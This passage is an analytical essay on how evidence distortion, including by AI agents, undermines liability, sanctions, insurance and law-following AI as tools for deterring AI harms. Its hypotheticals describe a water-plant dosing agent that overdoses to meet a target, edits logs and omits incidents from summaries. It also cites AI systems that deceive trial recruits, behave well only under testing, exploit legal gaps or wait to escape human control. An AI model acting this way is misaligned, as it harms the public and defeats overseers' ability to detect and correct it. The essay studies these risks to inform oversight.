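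Spending on distortion also deters a little, because having to pay to hide an outbreak gives the company another reason to avoid one. This fits the view in *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) that lawyers should see trials less as a way to discover the past and more as part of how law influences everyday behaviour. On that view, the main question is whether causing harm costs the company more than avoiding it. A wrong finding may weaken deterrence less than it seems to if the company paid heavily to get it. But the 400 victims receive none of the $4.5 million the company spends on distortion.

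### Where the cost of distortion comes from

Nobody has measured k for a real company, and the hundredfold fall is an assumption. Sanchirico's 2006 article gives examples of what makes hiding evidence expensive, and much of the expense comes from human labour and weakness.

Many large firms have a document retention policy, which is often in practice a programme for destroying documents. Employees tend to put the work off. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, saved money in 2000 by dismissing some of its shredding staff. By June 2001 its accountants on the Enron account were surrounded by paper that the policy required them to destroy. An AI agent with access to the files could apply the same policy every night.

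A good lie also takes preparation. The liar has to find contradictions in the story before an investigator does, by visiting other witnesses and checking details such as train times and sight lines. Sanchirico thinks successful liars probably spend at least as much time as the investigators. A language model can compare a story with thousands of documents in minutes, though it may miss some contradictions.

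Distorting a finding can also require accomplices, who then have to be kept quiet. If a manager tells her staff to shred documents, one of them may keep copies to trade for leniency. Giving the job to an AI agent leaves her with fewer people to keep quiet, but it may also create new evidence, because her instructions could survive in a transcript at the agent's developer. The expert in the 3M case left about 350 pages of this kind of evidence.

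Investigators and victims can use the same tools. Suppose that, in the model, better tools raise the victims' chance of winning against an undistorted defence from 50 to 80 percent. With a $100 million sanction and distortion costing $500,000 a unit, the burden rises only from $9.5 million to about $12.1 million, because the company responds with more distortion. Better tools help the victims much more if the tools uncover evidence that the company cannot counter.

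### Proof that the defendant cannot reach

Now suppose that independent traces, such as the hospital records, keep the chance of paying from falling below 10 percent however hard the company tries. The company stops after four units of distortion, which cost $2 million, because a fifth would achieve nothing. With a $100 million sanction its burden is

0.1 × $100 million + $2 million = $12 million

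That is still far below the harm, but a larger sanction now works:

0.1 × $500 million + $2 million = $52 million

The company would buy the $3 million sensor, which now saves it $5.2 million. Cheap AI no longer makes much difference to the burden, which falls only to $50.02 million if distortion costs $5,000 a unit instead of $500,000.

Large sanctions can therefore make up for distortion if some of the proof is beyond the defendant's reach and the defendant can pay. In this example the sanction is ten times the harm. In a damages suit, $450 million of it would be punitive damages, nine times the compensation, which is about the highest ratio courts are likely to allow under *State Farm*.

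A better record reduces the sanction the court needs. If a pump meter reports straight to a regulator and so keeps the chance of paying at 20 percent or more, a sanction of $250 million produces a burden of $50.75 million. Without such a meter, the court must double the sanction to produce about the same burden.

Sanchirico also prefers making distortion less productive to punishing it. He warns that simply making it harder may only cause people to try harder. In the model, if each unit of distortion costs $1 million instead of $500,000, and nothing limits how far p can fall, the company facing a $100 million sanction spends $6.1 million on distortion instead of $4.5 million. Its total burden rises from $9.5 million to $13.1 million, which improves deterrence, but more money is wasted on distortion. The 10 percent minimum, by contrast, cuts the company's spending on distortion to $2 million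 because spending more would not lower p any further.

The methods Sanchirico describes rely on human limits. A witness has to answer from memory without knowing the questions in advance, while the questioner can use notes and software. Prosecutors offer deals to conspirators, hoping one will betray the others. These methods should still work on the night manager, although AI could help him rehearse. They would do little to expose a false log, because questioning can't change what it contains. For that kind of evidence, a copy held by someone else is probably more useful.

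"Beyond reach" also depends on how much is at stake. With a $500 million sanction, each percentage point off the 10 percent minimum is worth $5 million to the company. A meter that nobody would tamper with to avoid a $100,000 fine might need guarding once its reading can decide a $500 million case.

### Results that depend on the formula

The square root comes from the chosen formula. Suppose instead that each unit of distortion halves the chance of paying, again starting from 50 percent. With a $100 million sanction and a cost of $500,000 a unit, the burden is about $3.8 million. Each doubling of the sanction leads the company to buy one more unit, so quadrupling the sanction raises the burden by only $1 million. Larger sanctions would then be nearly useless on their own. They would work better if distortion lowered the chance of paying more slowly than in the original formula.

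Whatever the formula, cheaper distortion never increases the company's burden, because the company could distort as much as before and pay less. The burden is also always at least a tenth of the sanction if the chance of paying the sanction cannot fall below 10 percent. With the halving formula and that 10 percent minimum, a $100 million sanction produces a burden of about $11.2 million, close to the earlier $12 million.

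The model also leaves out the victims' own efforts. If the victims receive all $500 million, they have as much at stake as the company and can afford a long investigation, but people who were never ill have a strong reason to join the claim. If $450 million goes to the state, fewer people will invent illnesses, but the company has ten times as much at stake as the victims. Under the simplified version of Froeb and Kobayashi's model, that difference alone would reduce the jurors' confidence that the agent was responsible from 80 percent to about 29 percent. A court that raises the sanction to offset a low chance that the company will pay could therefore make payment even less likely.

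All of this assumes that the sanction affects whoever distorts the evidence, which may not be true when an AI agent distorts it on its own initiative.

### Payments that leave less to gain from a false count

So far the company has paid either the whole sanction or nothing, but it might instead admit the outbreak and dispute its size. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study a related insurance problem in which a person with an uncertain income wants to share the risk with someone else. Both can see the income, but the earner can falsify the figure at a cost.

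The contract must leave the agent no reason to falsify the outcome. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best such contract keeps the payment fixed over a lower range of outcomes and then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of outcome. Full insurance would need a steeper payment, but that would give the agent a reason to lie, so the contract provides only partial insurance.

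The same trade-off applies to damages. Suppose the water company must spend $40,000 on expert fees and selective analysis to get one genuine victim removed from the count. If it owes the average harm of $125,000 per victim, it gains $85,000 from each removal. If it owes only $40,000 per victim, it gains nothing by lying, but its total payment for 400 victims falls from $50 million to $16 million. If AI cuts the cost of removing a victim to $4,000, damages must fall to $4,000 per victim, or $1.6 million in total, to eliminate the gain from lying.

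A regulator could restore the total with a fixed charge. The company would pay $34 million for any proven outbreak and $40,000 for each victim, which again makes $50 million for 400 victims. It would have no reason to lie about whether there were 400 victims or 350. Most of the payment would then depend on whether there was an outbreak. The company would have a very strong reason to deny that there was one, but the town's hospital records would make this much harder to deny than the exact count.

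An outbreak that made ten people ill would do $1.25 million of harm but cost the company $34.4 million under this scheme, so operators might take excessive precautions or leave the business. The scheme also suits fines better than damages, because in a damages suit each victim can claim her own loss.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) argues that harm-based penalties deter poorly when the offender has too little money to pay them. This matters more as the sanction grows. If a company has $60 million and a court orders it to pay $500 million, it loses $60 million and the rest has no effect on it.

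The water company in that position could afford to compensate everybody it injured. But if it has only a 10 percent chance of having to pay, its expected sanction is $6 million. With the $2 million it spends on distortion, its total burden is $8 million for a $50 million harm. It would need about $480 million in assets to face a burden of $50 million. Distortion extends Shavell's problem to companies that can afford to pay for the harm but not the multiplied sanction. A rich owner can also put a dangerous plant into a subsidiary with few assets.

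Compulsory insurance, which Weil has proposed for frontier AI, would make more money available to pay damages. It improves the company's incentives only if the premium falls when the company takes more care. Even then, the insurer bases the premium on what it expects courts to make it pay, so if courts find only a tenth of the harm, the premium will reflect only that tenth.

Before an accident, the insurer may insist on better sensors because they reduce claims, but afterwards it saves money if the court underestimates the harm, just as the company would without insurance. An insurer is therefore a doubtful choice as the only outside holder of the plant's records, and a regulator or independent auditor would be safer.

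### Errors that blame the innocent

A company that doses the water correctly might still have to pay if a court blames it for an ordinary stomach virus. In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Shavell show that this kind of error also weakens deterrence, because care is worth less to a company that may have to pay anyway.

In Becker's formula, the chance of paying after doing wrong then has to give way to the difference between that chance and the chance of paying without having done wrong. Suppose the company faces a 10 percent chance of paying $500 million if its agent poisons the town, and a 4 percent chance if the agent doesn't. Leaving aside what an innocent company spends on its defence, the burdens are

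- $52 million if the agent poisons the town;
- 0.04 × $500 million = $20 million if it doesn't.

Preventing the poisoning saves the company $32 million, which is less than the $50 million harm. Raising the sanction to $800 million would increase the saving to $50 million, but an innocent company would then expect to pay $32 million in each year that a virus goes round, and some careful operators would close. If the chance of wrongful blame rose to 10 percent, preventing the poisoning would save the company only the $2 million it would have spent on distortion, however large the sanction.

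AI could make courts more likely both to punish innocent companies and to clear guilty ones. Fake medical reports might persuade a court that a clean plant had poisoned people. A guilty water company could also shift the blame to an innocent valve maker. The valve maker would then learn that making good valves doesn't protect it from being punished, and the water company would learn that it can save money on sensors because someone else will be blamed.

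This is a reason to prefer better evidence to larger sanctions where both are possible. A larger sanction raises the expected payments of guilty and innocent companies by the same proportion, whereas an accurate pump meter makes a guilty company more likely to pay and an innocent one less likely to.

### Punishing the distortion itself

A court could also add a separate penalty for falsifying the log or misleading the jury. In the original model, with a $100 million sanction and no minimum chance of paying, distortion cuts the company's burden from $50 million to $9.5 million, a gain of $40.5 million. To remove that gain, the penalty has to exceed $81 million if the court has a 50 percent chance of proving the distortion, and $810 million if the chance is 5 percent.

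The company can also interfere with the proof needed to impose this penalty. In Sanchirico's account, a penalty for a cover-up discourages the cover-up but encourages those who still attempt it to hide it better. A penalty for hiding the cover-up has the same effect at the next level, and so on without end. The investment bank Morgan Stanley did something close to this in a Florida fraud suit. It stonewalled when a court ordered it to produce emails, and again when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

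Imposing the same penalty for each successive act of destroying evidence may not help. Suppose an offender who has shredded evidence can spend $1,000 to destroy the evidence of the shredding. This lowers his chance of being penalized for the shredding by two percentage points, but adds one point to his chance of a separate, equal penalty for the second act. His expected penalties fall by $4,000 if each penalty is $400,000 and by $10,000 if each is $1 million, so the larger penalty makes the second act more attractive.

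Penalties would have to rise at each step to prevent this, but a court can rarely tell a cover-up from the cover-up of a cover-up. US penalties have tended to fall at each step instead. Under the sentencing guidelines Sanchirico examined in 2006, a typical sentence for obstructing justice was about 18 months, and obstructing that prosecution added only about six months.

Adverse inferences and shifts in the burden of proof have a similar weakness if they apply only when the company is caught tampering with evidence. Suppose the sanction is $500,000, and a court that catches the company destroying evidence raises the company's chance of being held liable from 50 to 90 percent. The expected cost of being caught is then 40 percent of $500,000, or $200,000. Because that is less than the sanction it was trying to avoid, the company may well take the risk.

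This objection is weaker when everyone can see what triggers the inference. If a rule presumes a defect whenever an operator cannot produce a log, nobody has to prove a cover-up. Deleting the log more skilfully doesn't help the operator, because the log is still missing, though a false log might help.

Sanchirico also acknowledges limits to his argument. Penalties deter some cover-ups, and this may outweigh the extra effort that goes into hiding the rest. He would keep penalties for perjury and obstruction but rely on them less than the law relies on penalties for an offence like theft. In the water case, these penalties look most useful for acts that an outsider can detect. If a regulator holds fingerprints of the log, it can easily prove that someone altered an old entry, and a moderate penalty may be enough.

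Penalties can also push a company towards distortions that are harder to prove. The tax scholar Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when different kinds of evasion carry the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones that are hardest for the government to find. A company that faces the same penalty for every form of distortion would similarly avoid editing the log, and might instead commission 20 reconstructions and show the court the most favourable one. It would be hard to prove that this was worse than ordinary advocacy.

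#### Rewarding the company that comes forward

Large multipliers are unfair to honest defendants. With a $500 million sanction and a 10 percent minimum chance of paying, a company that distorts the evidence has a burden of $52 million. A company that doesn't distort it has a 50 percent chance of paying, so it expects to pay $250 million, five times the harm. A sanction large enough to make up for distortion by some companies therefore gives every other company a strong reason to distort evidence too.

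The economist Robert Innes has proposed a discount for offenders who report themselves. The water company could pay $50 million if it came forward immediately and risk $500 million if it didn't. Since its burden would be $52 million if it distorted the finding, reporting would be slightly cheaper. It would pay for exactly the harm it did, the victims would avoid a long trial, and nobody would spend anything on distortion.

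Sanchirico sees two problems with this. Some offenders are better at avoiding detection than others, and the state can't tell which. If another company could cut its chance of paying to 5 percent, its burden would be $29.5 million, so it would refuse the $50 million offer. A discount large enough to attract that company would let the first one off too lightly.

Companies may also report small violations to hide large ones. Sanchirico and Alexander Pfaff studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that rewarded companies for reporting their own violations, and found that the disclosed violations were disproportionately minor. The water company might promptly report a faulty sensor but not mention that its agent had ordered five times the normal dose. To guard against this, a regulator could give the discount only if the company hands over its complete logs and raw sensor data, and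 withdraw it if the hospital's or supplier's records later contradict them.

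## Whether findings of harm are more reliable than judgments of conduct

Even if a court can get the water-plant outbreak wrong, it may still be the best judge available. The main alternative is an evaluator who judges conduct, such as an inspector who decides whether the company tested its dosing agent responsibly, or a rater who scores the agent's answers while its developer trains it. Nobody appears to have measured how often courts and evaluators go wrong on the same AI harms, so the comparison has to start from the conditions they work under. The costs below are rough guesses.

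| | Court deciding whether there was harm | Evaluator rating conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent traces | Often plentiful, such as hospital records or wreckage | Often few, because the company or its system wrote most of the material |
| Opponent looking for errors | Victims with money at stake | Usually nobody |
| Time to re-examine | Years, plus appeals | Minutes for a rater, weeks for an inspector |
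| Cost of each judgment | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Cents for a rating, thousands of dollars for an inspection |
| Number of cases | Few, all after the harm | Up to millions, mostly before any harm |

### Where each has the advantage

The best argument for relying on findings of harm is that an AI system can't change evidence it never handled, however persuasively it writes. A rater judging an agent's conduct may have nothing to compare with the agent's own excellent account of its caution. A court deciding whether 400 patients were harmed can check the company's account against their blood tests, and the patients' lawyers have a strong reason to look for errors in that account.

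The number of judgments matters too. Suppose that raters reward a misleading answer in 2 percent of their ratings, while courts get 10 percent of their findings wrong. In a million ratings, the raters reward 20,000 misleading answers, and training strengthens the habits that produced them. In 20 trials, the courts make two mistakes, so an AI system gets far less practice at fooling them despite their higher error rate.

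The best argument for judging conduct is that an evaluator can look before anybody falls ill, and can look repeatedly. Suppose a daily inspection has only a 5 percent chance of noticing that the agent's settings allow a dangerous dose. If the inspections are independent, the chance of noticing within 60 days is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If the agent shows the inspectors the same false screen every day, though, 60 inspections are hardly better than one. An evaluator can also set a test whose answer she already knows, such as whether the agent raises an alarm when a broken probe feeds it readings in a simulated plant. A court can't rerun the outbreak, and it may reach its verdict long afterwards. In *Benavides* the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

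Some judgments of conduct are matters of fact. Shavell's hotel inspector can see whether the building has sprinklers, and a water inspector can see whether the pump has its own meter. Their findings are more reliable than a jury's decision about whether a chatbot caused somebody's depression. A finding seems reliable when people can check it against something the defendant doesn't control. Findings of harm meet that condition more often than judgments of conduct do, but with many exceptions.

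Findings of harm should therefore be more reliable than judgments of conduct for sudden physical injuries to identifiable people, such as those caused by vehicle crashes or contaminated water. Judgments of conduct should be more reliable for manipulation and for small increases in common misfortunes, as when a chatbot slightly raises the rate of psychological crises. A court can rarely connect the chatbot to one user's crisis, but an evaluator can run thousands of test conversations and count how often the chatbot encourages a distressed person to stop seeing friends. For breached servers, which is more reliable depends on whether the victim kept logs that the intruder couldn't edit.

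### Who feels the sanction

When reality "hits back" in training, the failed prediction changes the system that made it. A damages award takes money from a company, and the dosing agent behaves differently only if the company then retrains it, restricts its permissions, watches it more closely or replaces it. The verdict may also come after the company has retired the model.

The company can also respond in ways that leave the agent just as dangerous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a "wedge" between harm and liability. A company that destroys records of its negligence lowers its liability without preventing any accidents. Training can produce the same result by mistake. If the developer rewards the agent for every month without a reported incident, the agent gets the same reward for hiding an overdose as for preventing one.

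How a sanction fails depends on who is hiding what from whom.

#### The company and its system both gain from concealment

Suppose the company wants to keep its $50 million, and the agent has learned to avoid interruptions to its work. Without conspiring, the agent can leave the overdose out of its daily summary, and the company can fail to ask why the summary is so short.

Outcome-based sanctions are weakest here, because nobody inside the plant wants the truth to come out. The deterrence model applies in full, so a larger sanction mostly leads to more distortion unless some of the proof can't be tampered with. The company's main worry is that an engineer who noticed the overdose may talk.

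#### The system hides things from a company that wants to know

Now suppose the agent has a target for killing bacteria. It overdoses the water to meet the target and edits the log so that nobody will interfere, even though the company would happily have paid for an honest log.

The company probably can't escape liability by blaming the agent. Yao cites a California statute, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering its autonomy as a standalone defence. But a company that doesn't know what went wrong can't fix it, even though it wants to. Tripling the payment fails as a sanction because it doesn't give the company that information.

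Payment still gives the company a reason to buy a separate meter, and to stop using the agent if the company can't make it trustworthy. In episode 28 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Weil points out that courts in negligence cases ask whether a driver was speeding or texting but never whether the trip was worth the risk. He wants a developer that is unsure about a system to consider waiting six months for better tools. Strict liability can influence that choice, because the developer pays for the harm even if it did everything else carefully.

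The company wants to know about any overdose until the outbreak, when that knowledge could suddenly cost it $50 million. It is much easier to get a company to send its readings to an outsider while it still wants them to be accurate.

#### The AI system is the party sanctioned

Some proposals would make the AI system itself answerable. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional legal persons, such as corporations, which are devices for organising liability among human beings, from non-fictional ones, such as human beings, who have rights because of what they are. They argue that treating some advanced future systems as objects could make the law incoherent. The law-following AI proposal, discussed below, takes a middle position. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes it as a proposal under which an AI agent would bear legal duties and could be held to account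 without getting the full rights of a person.

If the agent had corporate status, it would need assets that a court could take to compensate victims. If its owner gave it $1 million to run a plant that can do $50 million of harm, the victims would face the same problem as victims of a subsidiary that has no money.

If the law sanctioned the system in its own right, a fine would deter it only if money could further its goals. A threat to delete or retrain it would work only if its goals led it to avoid those outcomes, which would also give it a reason to falsify the log. If 300 plants run the same agent, a court also has to decide whether one copy or all 300 should answer for the overdose, and punishing one may not deter the others. Sanctioning the system could help the fact-finder, because a company that no longer has to pay has less to lose by handing over its records.

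### Harm that no court could punish afterwards

All of this assumes that a court can still hear the case. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Weil, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a smaller disaster might still stop the legal system from working. A still smaller harm, such as a million deaths, would leave the courts open but bankrupt the defendant.

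The last of these limits may be low. Weil told AXRP that he understood the largest current insurance policies to cover around $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion covers about 1,000 deaths. Courts tend to use somewhat lower values. Tran adds that some cross-border catastrophes would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy them.

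The standard multiplier sets the sanction at S = h / p, where h is the harm and p is the chance of having to pay for it. For such a harm, p is zero, so no sanction is large enough, even if the court is perfectly accurate.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. If a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

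His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects and sue. The system was evidently willing to deceive people to reach its goal, and its developer probably could not have been sure that it would not do so on a larger scale.

The size of the award depends on two things. One is how much uninsurable risk the developer took by deploying the system. The other is how far precautions against the harm that happened would also have reduced that larger risk. In Weil's illustration, the odds that a system kills a million people are 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it wipes out humanity are one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are

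(0.0001 × 1 million) + (0.000001 × 8 billion) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

At $10 million each, that comes to $81 billion. Weil would spread that amount across the cases in which courts can still collect. Even so, the total is about eight times what he thinks insurers now cover, so a developer with less money than that would bear only part of the risk.

US law would have to change first. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. He wants to expand punitive damages, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, notes that limiting or barring them would make liability easier to insure.

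#### Whether it survives distortion

Weil doesn't expect juries to estimate these risks precisely. He says the scheme will work "as long as juries aren't systematically biased in one direction or the other", because random errors leave the expected payment about right. But distortion by the defendant is a systematic bias that always pushes the estimate down.

Leave extinction aside and take only the 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, a risk worth $1 billion. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of causing a near miss that ends in a successful suit. The award should then be $2 billion, so that the developer expects to pay $1 billion. Now suppose the developer halves the chance of a successful suit by settling early and losing records, and its experts persuade the jury that the risk was ten times smaller. The award falls to $200 million, and the expected payment is

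0.25 × $200 million = $50 million

That is 5 percent of the risk. The two distortions multiply each other.

The jury's estimate of the risk is especially easy to distort. Hospital records can prove that 40 trial participants fell ill, but there is no such record of the million deaths that might have happened. The jury has to decide what the developer should have thought the risk was when it deployed the system, so its estimate is a judgment of conduct and has the same weaknesses, even though the suit is about harm.

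A court could get some independent evidence by testing the same model in similar situations to see how often it does something worse. Weil would like to see such tests. The tests require access to the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Another way to limit distortion is to leave the jury less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula in which punitive damages rise with the number of items an incident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and says many of the items don't have yes-or-no answers. He would accept a statutory formula if juries could easily estimate its inputs. Where distortion is a serious threat, it may be worth losing some accuracy to get inputs that outsiders can verify, such as whether the system copied itself to another company's server.

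Weil himself points out that a developer might eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore give most weight to harms whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe, but the jury has to estimate that effect too. He also concedes that the scheme works poorly if developers expect few near misses.

A capable system could make near-miss suits rare. An essay in Noema describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system produces no clinical-trial scandal, and its record looks the same as a safe system's. Weil argues that expecting near-miss suits can deter developers even if none is ever brought, but a developer that believes its systems won't be caught has little reason to expect one. His proposal works reasonably well for systems that are clumsy or don't care about discovery, but it protects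 least against systems that conceal well, which are also the most likely to cause the harm he is trying to prevent.

### Rules applied before deployment

A regulator can demand precautions in advance, without waiting for a near miss. Weil objects that the regulator then has to know how large the risks are and what to do about them, whereas liability lets developers, who have most of the expertise, decide what to do. He accepts some rules, provided legislators specify that the rules don't displace liability.

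Enforcing rules also depends on fact-finding, but the regulator can choose which facts have to be established. An inspector can check that a pump has a meter the agent can't write to by looking at the pump, whereas to check that the company tested the agent responsibly, she has to judge a report that the company wrote. Simple rules like the one about the meter resist distortion well, though a plant can satisfy all of them and still be dangerous.

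A capable system may also look for gaps in the rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns about "legal zero-days", undiscovered weaknesses in legal frameworks that an AI system could exploit. Even a perfect compliance check won't find one, because the system has complied with the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

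### Compulsory insurance

Weil would pair rules with insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, rather than simply granting or refusing a licence, and the developer could deploy the system only after persuading an insurer to cover that amount. When the developer underrates the danger, deployment would then also depend on the judgment of a more cautious insurer.

Insurers, too, can reduce liability without reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers helped clients reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who buried damning information. He expects this to happen less under clearer and stricter liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. He would require only a few major AI developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophic risks. Ideally they would do so through a mutual, an insurer they own together, which would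 give each member a reason to monitor the others. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research.

An insurer has to estimate risks before it has seen many losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to influence prices, while the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They propose that insurers rely partly on performance tests. The premium would then depend on an evaluator's judgment of the system, so an agent that behaves well only when tested would lower its owner's premium. Concealment by the agent also undermines the first two criteria for an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which are that losses occur at random and that somebody can assess their probability and severity.

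For the largest harms, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point to how the US insures nuclear power. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs them. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the radiation from a nuclear accident, but after an AI catastrophe insurers might argue over whether an AI system caused it, and those responsible for each layer of coverage would have a reason to deny that one did.

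Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could also leave the people it protects worse off, even if it reduces risk. This would happen when the extra safety is worth less than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury.

### Independent incident investigation

Air-crash investigators look beyond the part that broke to learn why an accident happened. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call aviation the gold standard because its investigators trace the decisions on maintenance, training and communication that led to a failure. At the water plant, such investigators would ask who set the alarm thresholds and whether anyone ignored a warning from the tests.

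Such an investigation needs most of what a court needs, including logs and access to the model, and developers can object that access exposes trade secrets. It can also reveal facts that a damages suit would not, since the parties want to win and may settle before anyone learns the cause.

Liability can make investigation harder. The same report says companies and insurers bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It recommends anonymous reporting, modelled on a NASA scheme for aviation, and changes to the rules on disclosing evidence in court. It also recommends that insurers ask for a structured incident report before settling a major claim.

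Keeping reports out of court should make staff more candid, but the 400 victims may need those reports to prove their case. One compromise would keep employees' statements to investigators out of court but let both sides use the raw logs and sensor data. The victims would lose some admissions but keep the evidence that is hardest to replace. Investigators would also need the power to choose which records they see, as the outside review of the Hugging Face attack showed.

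### Designing AI agents to obey the law

All the alternatives so far put pressure on companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and such agents could commit many of the crimes and civil wrongs that people commit with computers.

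An agent like this would help prevent the largest harms by refusing to take part in them. It would also help the fact-finder, because it would refuse if the water company told it to delete a log that the law required the company to keep.

But someone has to establish that the agent follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that it is essential to verify this before giving agents government power, including that they will obey the law even when told to break it. Whoever verifies this is judging conduct, and an agent that obeys the law only while being watched could pass.

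Later work has considered why an agent would obey the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that systems might need to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, because a system that only tries to avoid penalties will exploit gaps in the rules. Such a system would also have a reason to break the law when it was unlikely to be caught. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars, without trying to state a consensus.

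An agent that always obeys the law could still distort a case, because much distortion is legal. It would refuse to falsify the dosing log, but it could pick out the few documents that help the company and advise settling before anyone tests the valve.
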